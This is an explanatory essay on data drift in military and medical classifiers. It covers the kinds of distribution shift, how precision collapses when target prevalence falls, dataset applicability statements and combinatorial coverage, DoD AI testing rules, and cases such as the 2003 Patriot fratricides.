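# Monitoring data drift and setting time limits on training data for military and safety-critical classifiers

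## Why training data stops matching the field

Data drift occurs when the data a classifier receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a radar return, to one of a set of classes, for example tank or truck, tumour or healthy tissue, attack or ordinary network traffic. To train it, people collect inputs, label each one with its true class, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. The model learns only from these examples, which come from certain places, months and sensors. When an army or a hospital uses it somewhere else, or at a later date, its error rate can rise with no change in the software and no warning to the user.

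### What a test score measures

Before release, developers test the model on labelled examples that they kept out of training. Suppose it gets 94% of them right. That figure is an average over the inputs in the test, and it carries over to the field only if the field supplies the same kinds of input in the same proportions. Let x be an input, y its true class, and P(x, y) the joint distribution, meaning the probability of meeting that input together with that class. If h(x) is the classifier's answer, then

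accuracy = Σ P(x, y) · [h(x) = y]

where the sum runs over all pairs of input and class, and the bracket equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Training fixes h. Nothing fixes P. Put a different P into the same formula and a different accuracy comes out, although the model is identical to the last digit.

Most of machine learning assumes that training data and field data are independent draws from one distribution. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) assume instead that the two joint distributions differ, and ask what can still hold. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report for the US Air Force, performance measurements are not valid for operations unless the training data represent the defined deployment conditions. The committee wants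 data that are sound (every example is a legitimate input) and complete (the examples cover everything the system might meet), and it considers completeness much harder to achieve. Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difficulty in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* with a model that learned to recognise mobile phones before smartphones existed. It could have scored 100% at the time but would do very badly on photographs taken today.

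A broad training set does not by itself ensure that a classifier performs well in all the conditions it covers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon trained on many biomes but validated only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning fits it more closely to the validation setting, and it may end up performing worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them. The paper gives no measurements for this case, but the mechanism is ordinary overfitting, so someone has to record the validation conditions as well as the training conditions.

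### Three ways the distribution can change

The joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is the probability of a class given the input. P(y) is how common each class is (its prevalence), and P(x | y) describes what members of a class look like. The kinds of drift differ in which of these changes.

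In *input shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer a military scenario: a targeting model that learned in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A truck on sand is still a truck, but the model has never seen sand. The medical counterpart, from Ackerman and colleagues, is an X-ray lamp that weakens with age, so that the images slowly stop resembling the ones the model learned from. It may seem odd that a classifier should fail when the relation between input and class has stayed put. The reason is that the model only approximates that relation, and approximates it badly wherever examples were thin; González and colleagues point to exactly this case, in which a sparsely sampled region of inputs becomes common after release. (The fixed P(y | x) is also an idealisation. If the lamp gets so dim that a tumour and a shadow give the same image, that factor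 has moved as well.)

*Prevalence shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. The classes become more or less common, but each looks the same as before. For example, a drone moves from watching an assembly area near the front to watching a highway where nearly everything is civilian. Or a hospital screens the general population with a mammogram classifier trained on patients whom doctors had already referred as suspicious. Cancers are far rarer in the general population but look the same.

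The remaining kind is *concept shift*, in which the class of a given input, or the probability of that class, changes for some reason other than a change in how common the classes are. For example, once the enemy sets out inflatable tanks as decoys, an aerial image that used to mean "tank" almost every time means it much less often. González and colleagues give the medical example of a virus that mutates and produces different symptoms, so that the old signs no longer point to the disease. They regard concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning system, which seems right because the training examples themselves have become wrong.

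Real deployments mix input shifts and prevalence shifts. A move from forest to desert changes the background and probably the share of targets too. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes the combination formally. After any sequence of these shifts, the ratio of the new probability of a pair (x, y) to the old one is a product, h(x) · g(y), where h depends only on the input and g only on the class. (This h is a weight on inputs, not the classifier's answer above.) Some shifts don't fit this form. If military vehicles get new camouflage while civilian traffic looks the same, the inputs change for one class only. In general, no such product can describe that change if the two classes ever look alike, and a correction that assumes the product form will then be wrong.

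### The example classifier

Prevalence shift affects the model least of the three, but it can be ruinous for the person acting on the model's output. Take a hypothetical drone-mounted classifier that flags vehicles as military targets. Its *recall* is the share of targets that it flags, its *false-positive rate* is the share of non-targets that it flags, and its *precision* is the share of flagged vehicles that are targets. At release, the classifier has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and 20% of the vehicles it scans are targets. It then moves to an area where 2% of vehicles are targets.

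| Per 1,000 vehicles | 20% are targets | 2% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 200 | 20 |
| Targets flagged (recall 0.90) | 180 | 18 |
| Non-targets present | 800 | 980 |
| Non-targets flagged (false-positive rate 0.05) | 40 | 49 |
| All flags | 220 | 67 |
| Precision | 82% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 94.9% |

With recall r, false-positive rate f and prevalence π, the general formula is

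precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

At release, about four in five flags were right. After the move, nearly three in four are wrong, although neither the model nor the vehicles have changed. Recall and false-positive rate hold steady because each is measured within a single class, and pure prevalence shift does not change what each class looks like. González and colleagues use this point to show why some methods of estimating prevalence still work under this kind of drift. Precision depends on both classes, so it changes with their proportions.

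In the last row of the table, accuracy rises slightly because the classifier is better at recognizing non-targets than targets and now sees more non-targets. Ackerman and colleagues argue that a change in class proportions is not data drift, since it would not normally affect accuracy. Judged by accuracy alone, they would be right about this case, but accuracy does not help an operator decide whether to fire on a flagged vehicle.

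The steady recall depends on the targets looking the same, but the "target" class usually covers several kinds of object. Suppose the example classifier catches 95% of tracked vehicles and 75% of wheeled ones, and that three quarters of the targets at release are tracked. Overall recall is then 0.90. If the enemy loses most of its armour and three quarters of the targets are now wheeled, recall drops to 0.80, even with no new vehicle type or camouflage. González and colleagues call this local covariate shift. Their example is plankton surveys, where biologists group many species into a few coarse classes and a bloom of one species changes the overall appearance of its class. If the subclasses were labelled, this would simply be prevalence shift, so it is worth recording the vehicle type as well as "target" when labelling.

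### The names for drift

Other papers give these terms different meanings. In *Frouros* (2022), which describes a software library for drift detection, "data drift" covers only a change in P(x), and "concept drift" covers a change in P(y | x). *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terminology by using "dataset shift" as the umbrella term for covariate, prior probability and concept shift, a scheme that *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) sets out. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) reports that new terms kept appearing afterwards. Even one research group at IBM defines drift in two ways. It produced the paper that excludes class proportions from data drift, but its *Detection of Data Drift and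 Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2020) counts any change in inputs or classes as drift and creates drift in its experiments by altering the class proportions.

Some of the disagreements have practical consequences. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(y | x) fixed, whereas the usual definition fixes P(x | y). An engineer who applied the paper's definition to the example classifier would conclude that a vehicle with a given appearance is as likely to be a target on the highway as near the front, and would leave the model's probability scores uncorrected. But by Bayes' rule, those scores have to change when prevalence does.

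From here on, *data drift* means any change between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and true classes, including predictable changes. Its kinds are input shift, prevalence shift and concept shift, as defined above. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) counts only unforeseeable change as drift, arguing that hot summers and cool winters are part of the concept. That makes sense for a model that has learned from a full year of data. For a classifier whose training examples all date from July, snow is drift, although its predictable timing makes it easier to plan for.

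### Why the military case is harder

Every field has trouble checking whether its classifiers were right. Ackerman and colleagues note that in business applications labels are often expensive or late, and that the experts who could supply them may be unavailable. In medicine, a biopsy usually settles what a scan showed, but after a military strike the wreckage may lie where nobody can inspect it, and a vehicle that the classifier passed over drives away. Any follow-up concentrates on flagged vehicles, so it can provide an estimate of precision but not of recall, because missed targets are not counted.

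Important targets are also rare. At a prevalence of 2%, analysts would have to establish the true class of about 5,000 randomly chosen vehicles to find 100 targets, and a recall of 0.90 measured on 100 targets would still have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The National Academies committee says that data on rare events are extremely challenging to gather and that simulation is the only source of data on events that have not happened yet. Those events include a new missile launcher's first day in the field and most of what would happen in a future war.

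Military data also drifts because the enemy reacts to the classifier, whereas an X-ray lamp ages whether or not a classifier reads its images. An enemy who works out what the drone flags will throw nets over vehicles, move them at night or park them among lorries, and will put decoys where the vehicles used to be. Nets change what targets look like and decoys change what non-targets look like. In both cases the same image now has a different probability of being a target, which is concept shift. Because the enemy keeps the tricks that work, this drift concentrates on the classifier's weak spots, which ordinary drift may miss. The rates of decline that researchers have measured in civilian settings are therefore probably too low for military use.

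### Faults that resemble drift

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the examples or their labels before training. A poisoned classifier is wrong from the start under the conditions the attacker chose, even if field data match the training set perfectly. Comparing old data with new will therefore not reveal the poisoning, but control over who supplied and handled the examples might.

A sensor fault is closer to drift. A cracked lens changes P(x), so it counts as input shift under the definitions above, and González and colleagues use partial sensor damage as their standard example. It is still worth treating separately because the remedy is to replace the lens. If a team instead retrains on images from the cracked lens, the classifier will suit that one drone but fit the rest of the fleet poorly.

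A single unusual input is not drift, because a distribution is a property of many inputs and one strange vehicle is almost no evidence that it has changed. The model may still get that vehicle completely wrong. Ackerman and colleagues cite a well-known example in which a classifier recognised a picture of a panda with about 60% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with more than 99% confidence after someone added noise. Their paper on outliers uses separate methods to flag such inputs for a person to review, alongside statistical tests for drift in the whole stream. If strange inputs become a steady share of the stream, though, the distribution has changed and the problem is drift.

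### Stale training data and stale target records

Military organisations also keep records on individual places, such as where a building stands, who uses it and when someone last checked it. These records can go out of date even when every classifier works correctly. People confuse this problem with stale training data because both involve old imagery and both can lead to a strike on the wrong target.

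On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Other tallies differ somewhat. The site had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays Bloomberg's investigation, says that walls separated the school from the military area by around 2017 and that an analyst noted changes in 2019, in a system separate from the main targeting database. That database continued to list the site as a military facility. SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports, citing CNN's sources, that the targeting systems contained warnings that some Iranian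 records were outdated, and that commanders approved some strikes anyway. Much of this rests on unnamed officials, and the Pentagon had not released its own report when the Bloomberg story appeared in October.

None of these accounts describes an image classifier mistaking a school for a barracks. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. Bloomberg's later reporting lists over-reliance on AI, in that some staff expected the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that pools intelligence for targeting, to detect outdated or contradictory records. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Retraining a classifier would not have changed the database entry; someone needed to look at the site again and correct it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran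 school strike* adds that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt the target.

An army could verify every record it owns this week and still field a drone whose classifier learned from vehicles that the enemy has since repainted. Outdated records can also corrupt the training data if developers take their labels from a target database. An old entry might label a photograph of a school as a military building. If developers take the test labels from the same database, the classifier will be marked correct for repeating the mistake.

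## Stating the missions, places and adversary conditions a dataset covers

An army needs a written record of what the training data contained to notice when field data have moved away from them. This record, called a *statement of applicability*, lists the missions, places, sensors, targets and adversary conditions for which users may rely on a dataset. Without one, an officer who wants to send a drone somewhere new has only a test score to go by, and the score doesn't show where it no longer applies.

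The people who collect the data should write the statement during collection, because much of the information is hard to recover later. Someone looking through the images five years later could still see snow, but couldn't tell that there are no vehicles with nets because the unit that lent the vehicles had none.

### The fields of the statement

The statement should begin with the mission and what users may do with the classifier's output. At release, 18% of the example classifier's flags are wrong. If a flag only makes an analyst look at a picture, a wrong one wastes a few seconds, but if it leads straight to a strike, it can kill many people. The statement should also cover what users may conclude when there is no flag. With a recall of 0.90, the classifier misses one target in ten, and no analyst will look at those. A commander who assumes a road is empty because nothing was flagged is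 relying on the classifier very differently from one who checks each flag.

Region and terrain are better described by named districts and types of ground, with the number of images from each, than by a label such as "Eastern Europe", which is too broad to be useful. Season and light need the same level of detail, covering months, hours, height of the sun, snow and leaves on the trees. For the sensor, the collectors record the camera model, resolution, video compression, flying height and viewing angle. The angle matters because a lorry looks like a rectangle from directly above but shows its wheels from the side.

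The target field lists each vehicle type and variant, and it should give the number of individual vehicles as well as the number of images. Ten thousand photographs of three tanks mostly show the same paint and stowed gear. Civilian objects should be listed as carefully, since the false-positive rate depends on them. A rate of 0.05 among cars and tractors may not hold among fuel lorries and construction machines, which look more like military vehicles.

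The dataset's description should also state whether the adversary used concealment, decoys or electronic interference. Jamming can degrade the video link or give the drone a false position, so that it applies the settings for the wrong district. For data from a test range, the entry for all three is usually "none", and someone should write that down, because a reader cannot tell from a blank field whether there were no decoys or nobody checked. Collection dates come last, listed separately for each source, because a library that runs from 2015 to 2026 may hold almost nothing from after 2016. Any expiry date should appear beside them.

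For each condition listed, readers need to know whether developers tested the classifier under it, only trained it there, or had no examples of it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical weapon trained on many biomes but validated only in temperate Europe. A list that didn't separate training from testing would hide the lack of validation in the other biomes. Readers also need the number of test targets for each condition, because a classifier that catches 9 targets out of 10 could have a true recall anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

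### Operational design domains and radar operating conditions

Car makers already write something similar. Standard J3016, from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines the *operational design domain* as the operating conditions for which a driving automation system is specifically designed, including weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features. For example, a traffic-jam assistant's domain might be divided motorways, at speeds below 60 km/h and without snow, and its maker does not claim that it works outside those conditions.

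The European Union Aviation Safety Agency adopted the idea for machine learning in its 2024 concept paper and refined it by separating the operating conditions of the whole aircraft system from those of the learned component. The agency expects applicants to trace one set of conditions to the other, and requires them to show that their data are complete and representative with respect to the component's domain. The data requirement matters because a design domain states only what the maker intends to cover, and a maker can list "rain" in the domain while having only forty rainy images.

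An operational design domain mostly describes surroundings that don't react. Radar engineers have a scheme that is closer to military needs, and researchers have measured how much accuracy drops under it. They test classifiers under two kinds of condition, using public radar images of military vehicles from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition programme (MSTAR), which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force ran in the 1990s. Under *standard operating conditions*, the classifier learns from vehicles seen at 17 degrees below the horizontal and must recognise the same ten types at 15 degrees. *Extended operating conditions* introduce a larger difference, such as a 30-degree angle or vehicles with other equipment fitted.

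Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, measured 99.1% accuracy under standard conditions and 96.1% at a steeper angle of 30 degrees, so errors rose from about 1 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The steeper angle probably reduces accuracy by more than this, because the 30-degree test has only four vehicle types to tell apart. When the vehicles' version or equipment changed, accuracy stayed close to 99%.

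These results suggest stating the viewing angle as a range, with a measured score at each end. They are less useful for predicting performance on a real mission, because each extended test changes mainly one condition. An enemy may simultaneously cover the vehicles with nets, move them at night and choose a place where the drone has to look from far off to the side.

### Counting the combinations that are missing

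Suppose the people collecting images for the drone also change one condition at a time. Their baseline is forest, daylight, bare vehicles and a steep viewing angle. They photograph some vehicles in desert, some at night, some under nets and some from a shallow angle, each time keeping the other three conditions at the baseline. The dataset then has no images of a desert at night or of a netted vehicle from a shallow angle. A statement written field by field would still list all of these conditions as covered, because each one appears in some of the images.

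*Combinatorial coverage* is a count of such gaps. Four factors form six pairs, and if each factor has two values, each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 24 in total. The one-at-a-time dataset lacks one combination for each pair, the one where both factors depart from the baseline. For a mission that may meet all 24 combinations, 6 of them, or 25%, are therefore uncovered. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, works through an example that also has 24 combinations, of which 19 are present. It also gives the example of a vehicle simulation that contains snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine.

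Testers borrowed the method from ordinary software. Kuhn and colleagues report that a series of studies there traced most failures to one or two input parameters. It is far from clear that the same holds for a classifier that has learned its rules from images, but starting with pairs of parameters takes little effort.

Most missions don't need every possible combination. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) therefore adapted the measure to compare two datasets with each other. If M is the set of value pairs that occur in the mission and D the set that occurs in the training data, then

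uncovered share = |M \ D| / |M|

where M \ D means the pairs in M that are absent from D, and the bars mean "the number of". In use, M can come from reconnaissance images or from a planner's list of what to expect.

The choice of M can change the uncovered share considerably. A mission that flies only over desert and only at night, with vehicles netted or bare and angles steep or shallow, involves 13 pairs: one of terrain with light, four of terrain with netting or angle, four of light with netting or angle, and four of netting with angle. These include all six missing pairs, so the uncovered share is 6/13, or 46%. The training data fit this narrower mission worse than the general one.

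### The satellite-imagery experiment

In *ATTL*, Ahamed, Aggarwal, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) tested the measure on a real change of location. They split 32,000 satellite images of California, each 20 by 20 pixels and a quarter of them showing an aeroplane, into 21,151 from the south and 10,849 from the north. A neural network trained on the southern images to detect planes scored 98% on southern images and 92.19% on northern ones, so its error rate roughly quadrupled within one state, even though the task and the kind of image were the same.

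The dataset described its images only by location, so the researchers computed their own factors: the average and variance of red, green, blue, hue, saturation and luminance. They divided each of these 12 factors into three bins and paired each bin with the label (plane or no plane), giving 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairs. The northern images contained 67 pairs, 8 of which (12%) never occurred in the south. The southern images contained 60, of which only 1 (2%) was missing from the north. When the researchers trained a model on the north and tested it on the south, accuracy did not drop. The south had about twice as many images, so the number of images was a poor guide to how well a model would perform in the other region.

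They then used the gaps to choose which northern images to add to the southern training set. They picked images with combinations that the southern set lacked, this time counting groups of three, four or five values. As a control, they added the same number of northern images at random. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Northern images added | Accuracy, chosen by gaps | Accuracy, chosen at random |
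|---|---|---|
| None | 92.19% | 92.19% |
| 150 | 94.22% | 94.12% |
| 395 | 96.47% | 94.90% |
| 879 | 97.08% | 96.15% |

With 395 well-chosen images, the network did slightly better than with 879 random ones. An army that has to risk a drone for every new picture would benefit greatly from needing fewer images. But part of the advantage may be an artefact, because Ahamed and colleagues moved every image with a missing combination into the training set, which left an easier test set than the random selection did. They acknowledge this and suggest holding some of those images back for testing. The link between coverage and lost accuracy also rests on only two data points, one for each direction between a single pair of regions.

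### Covered conditions can still fail

The strongest evidence that coverage does not guarantee accuracy comes from researchers who favour coverage as a measure. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark it is, and which region it falls into when a second network compresses the image to a few numbers. An image counted as covered if each of the six pairs of its factor values had occurred among the upright digits.

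At a rotation of 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of the covered images correctly, compared with 18% of the uncovered ones. The coverage measure identified the harder images at every angle tested. But coverage did not mean the network was safe to rely on, since it still misclassified about half of the covered images at 45 degrees.

The overall share of uncovered pairs is even less useful for predicting accuracy. When images were rotated 15 degrees, 7% of their pairs were missing from the training data and accuracy was 95%. At 75 degrees, the missing share was again 7%, but accuracy was 20%. Cody and colleagues report another measure that rises steadily as accuracy falls, and they present it as a refutation of critics who see no link between coverage and error. But that measure is the share of training pairs that no longer occur in the rotated images. A planner who wants to know what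 the training data lack for a mission needs the first measure, which barely changed as accuracy fell.

The correlation with error depends heavily on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the compressed-image factor, the correlation vanished, because loops and darkness barely change when a digit is rotated. Similarly, a military dataset statement could record terrain and season in detail but omit viewing angle. It could then show full coverage despite a change in viewing angle that causes errors.

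The count also does not distinguish between one example and a thousand. A single photograph of a netted vehicle in the desert marks that pair as covered, but as Ahamed and colleagues point out, a model that learns statistically can rarely learn from a single observation. A dataset that covers every pair may also still lack some groups of three, and the pair count does not show which.

The coverage count cannot detect concept shift. Inflatable tanks in a place and season that the dataset covers match it in terrain, light, angle and apparent vehicle type, so the count will not flag them unless "decoys present" is itself a factor, and the drone cannot observe that. I would therefore use the count only as a reason to withhold approval for an uncovered pair until someone has tested it. Accuracy on covered pairs still has to be assessed separately.

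### What the US Department of Defense requires

In December 2024, the Department of Defense made some of this record-keeping compulsory for American weapons programmes. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs the operational testing of systems that contain AI. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which models such as classifiers are trained on labelled examples, and does not yet cover generative AI or reinforcement learning.

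Under the manual, each programme must have a data management and validation plan that documents how the developers prepared the data, the data's quality, suitable uses and limits, and the training set's operational context and history. The test strategy must include a *data card*, a short document on a dataset's sources, collection and labelling methods, and intended use. Testers must also describe how the training data relate to the test data, including how well the data cover the expected operating conditions. A statement of applicability would satisfy much of this. The wording on whether datasets represent operations is weaker: they "should be operationally representative".

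The manual divides data into four sets. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another from the same population. They share a third, a test set, with the government's testers so that both sides measure the same thing. The fourth, the independent test set, has no examples in common with the others. Developers never see it, which guards against overfitting because they cannot tune a model to it. It must include both familiar inputs and inputs unlike the training data, and it should grow over time. Strong results on familiar inputs may hide poor results on unfamiliar ones in a single score, so testers should report results for each condition separately.

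Testers must also set criteria for whether a test is adequate. The manual suggests measures such as how similar the test set is to the training set, and whether the combinations of features in a dataset match those in the operating environment. The second is essentially combinatorial coverage, though the manual doesn't use that term. The manual sets no pass mark for either measure, so a programme could report that 30% of combinations are uncovered and still comply.

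None of this works without access to the training data, which contractors often regard as their property. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for getting that data and its descriptive records to the testers, and for securing the rights. Coverage has an advantage here, as Cody and colleagues note: testers can compute it without seeing the inside of the model. (Other provisions of the manual, on monitoring and on reverting to earlier versions, take effect once a system is in the field.)

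I think the source of the independent test set is a weakness. The people who build it are to base it on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning. An enemy tactic that no planner foresaw will be missing from both the training data and the independent test set.

### How long a mission lasts and how far it reaches

A mission can start inside the stated conditions and end outside them. A drone that takes off at three on an October afternoon may be filming in the dark by six, and one that follows a convoy may leave the farmland where it was tested and enter a town. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy by the research centre CNA, treats this as a separate risk. It groups 565 questions for developers and commanders under 13 headings. One of these, "mission duration and geographic extent", addresses the concern that a mission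 may last so long or range so far that the risk assessment made beforehand no longer applies.

They list practical remedies as questions. Can the commander shorten the mission, or divide the area, until conditions are roughly uniform within each part? Can a timer or a geographic fence switch off the autonomous functions? Can the system compare the conditions assumed at the start with those it senses just before it acts, and abort if they differ? This comparison would work well for light, position and height, which a drone can measure, but badly for decoys because a drone has no way to measure them. Other questions are whether the approval documents record the conditions that would void the approval, and whether the end user has a list of the conditions that call for a new test.

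Stumborg and colleagues say less about the age of training data. Their questions on data provenance cover custody, origin, labels and modifications, but none sets a maximum age. Under test and evaluation, they ask whether anyone has validated the relevance of the training data to the intended environment. They also ask whether developers look for "temporal bias", meaning that the context has changed, perhaps imperceptibly, so that the training data are no longer valid. That is the right question, but they list it under the development phase, before most of the change has happened. They do suggest an expiry time for the targets that an operator gives the system during a mission, after which the operator must select and verify targets again. The same rule could apply to the data used to train the system to recognize targets.

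### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In another incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules by hand, whereas a modern classifier learns from examples. But those rules, and the crews' training, also rested on assumptions about what would be in the sky.

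The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. The board judged the system's philosophy, displays and software a poor match for those conditions.

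This is an extreme case of the example classifier's prevalence problem. A system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000 will make about four such mistakes in 41,000 sorties. In a war with massed missile raids and few friendly flights, the same error rate might never have been noticed.

A statement of applicability for Patriot would have listed "heavy missile attack, few friendly aircraft nearby" in the mission field, and a planner could have compared that with the air campaign about to begin. This might not have been enough, because the board also blamed the electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft and the batteries' poor connection to the wider air-defence network. The identification system had performed badly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had got it fixed. A written limit helps only if somebody has the authority to refuse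 a mission because of it.

### A statement for the example classifier

The statement for the hypothetical drone classifier might describe its test set as 2,000 vehicles, of which 400 are targets (300 tracked and 100 wheeled).

| Field | Covered and tested | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Mission and use | Watching roads and fields; each flag goes to an analyst | Authorising fire; treating an area without flags as empty |
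| Region and terrain | Two named districts: farmland, woodland, dirt and paved roads | Towns, mountains, desert |
| Season and light | May to September, sun at least 10° above the horizon | Snow, bare trees, dusk, night |
| Sensor and angle | One daylight camera, 300–800 m up, 30–60° below the horizontal | Thermal cameras, shallower angles |
| Targets | Tracked (recall 0.95) and wheeled (0.75), from 40 individual vehicles | Missile launchers, variants newer than the data |
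| Civilian objects | Cars, vans, tractors (false-positive rate 0.05) | Heavy lorries, buses, construction machines |
| Concealment and decoys | Vehicles in the open or under trees | Nets (some in training, none in the test); decoys |
| Electronic interference | None during collection | Jammed video, false satellite positions |
| Collection dates | 4 May to 20 September 2026 | Later changes to vehicles or tactics |
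| Missing combinations | | Military vehicles on paved roads |

The last row records a combination missing from the dataset that the other fields would not show. The dataset includes paved roads and military vehicles, but only civilian vehicles appear on the paved roads. The classifier may have learned to treat anything on a paved road as harmless.

Now a brigade asks to use the drone for the last two weeks of October. It wants to watch a highway in one of the two districts day and night, both to spot military vehicles among the traffic and to know when the road is clear of them. Intelligence officers expect about 2% of the vehicles to be military, and three quarters of those to be wheeled.

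The district, camera and height match the dataset, but the share of targets and the mix of target types do not. With three quarters of the targets wheeled, recall would be 0.80 at best, so the classifier would flag at most 16 of the 20 targets in 1,000 vehicles. At the old false-positive rate it would also flag 49 civilian vehicles, so at best about one flag in four would be right. However, a highway carries many heavy lorries, and nobody has tested the classifier on them. If the false-positive rate there were 0.10, the false flags would double to 98 and at best about one flag in seven would be right. If the classifier has indeed learned to ignore vehicles on tarmac, recall could be far below 0.80.

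A sensible decision is to approve part of the request. The drone may fly while the sun is at least 10 degrees above the horizon, which is about seven and a half hours a day at 50 degrees north in late October. Flags go to analysts, who should know beforehand that most will be wrong. October is just outside the tested season, so the approval ends early if the trees lose their leaves or snow falls. In the first days, the team runs a *labelled audit*, a test on new images whose true classes people have established without the classifier's help. With 500 civilian vehicles from the highway, the team can measure a false-positive rate near 0.05 to within about two percentage points.

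The officer in charge refuses the night flights because they would need a thermal camera, and the classifier has never been given images from one. The officer also forbids anyone to conclude from an absence of flags that the road is clear. Before the officer could reconsider that ban, the team would have to drive military vehicles along a paved road under the drone and count how many the classifier flags. If recall were 0.80, a hundred passes would measure it to within about eight percentage points, or less precisely if the same few vehicles made every pass. Even that good a result would mean missing one target in five, so the officer would probably keep the ban.

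## How fast classifiers lose accuracy

The example classifier's recall of 0.90 comes from images taken in the same five months as its training images, so it measures how well the classifier worked last summer. An officer deciding whether to rely on it next spring needs to know how similar classifiers performed months or years after training. Researchers have measured this mostly for malware detectors and network traffic classifiers, for which new, dated examples arrive every day. The losses range from almost nothing over several years to as much as 14% from one week to the next.

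### Splitting the test data by date

Developers usually shuffle their labelled examples and hold some back at random for testing. In *tenfold cross-validation*, a common version, they divide the shuffled data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Shuffling puts examples from every month into both training and test sets, so the classifier is never tested on data from a later period than its training data.

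Suppose the enemy starts covering lorries with nets in August. If the images are shuffled before they are split into training and test sets, the classifier trains on some of the August images, and its test accuracy overstates how well a classifier put into service in July would have recognised lorries under nets. Drone video makes the overestimate worse because consecutive frames of one lorry are nearly identical, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set.

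Splitting the data by date avoids this. Developers train only on examples from before a cut-off date and test on later ones, preferably month by month. For the example classifier, they could train on May to July, then measure recall in August and again in September. After testing, they can train the release version on all the data.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) set out rules for such tests in *TESSERACT* after finding that random splits and unrealistic class shares had inflated published results for malware detectors. Every training example must be older than every test example. Within each test period, both classes must come from the same dates, since otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old from new. For instance, if all the malicious apps in a dataset predate a certain Android function, the classifier can learn to label any app that uses the function as harmless. A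 dataset with tanks from a 2024 exercise and civilian cars from 2026 would have the same flaw.

The last rule is that the test must contain a realistic share of each class. This matters because most of these studies report the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Like precision, F1 depends on prevalence. When the example classifier moved to an area with fewer targets, its F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.41, although its recall and false-positive rate did not change. A falling F1 is therefore evidence of a worse classifier only if prevalence stayed roughly the same.

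### A year of network traffic

*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (Soukup, Plny and colleagues, 2025) followed a classifier through all of 2022. The classifier used the sizes, timing and directions of packets to identify which web service an encrypted connection belonged to. The data came from an internet provider's backbone. The researchers trained two copies of the model, a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, on one week of traffic. They left one copy alone and retrained the other whenever a drift detector raised an alarm.

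Over the year, the untouched copy averaged an F1 of 0.55 and the retrained copy 0.86. The largest loss came suddenly in March, when F1 dropped for most services. The researchers attribute this drop to changes in the network's monitoring equipment, which are comparable to replacing the camera in the drone example. Later changes came every few months, and a gradual one at the end of the year required a series of retrainings. A model retrained halfway through a gradual change learns a transitional state that soon goes out of date.

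The retrained copy needed 33 updates, an average of one every eleven days, though they came in clusters and months sometimes passed between updates. Each update also required correct labels, which are easy to get in this field because the opening message of a connection usually contains the server's name. An army that had to establish the true class of every vehicle could not expect to update its classifier this often.

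Soukup and colleagues write in their discussion that today's traffic classifiers lose significant precision within a week or two, but they don't measure this directly. In their experiment, the big drop came about two months after training, although the data began to shift almost immediately.

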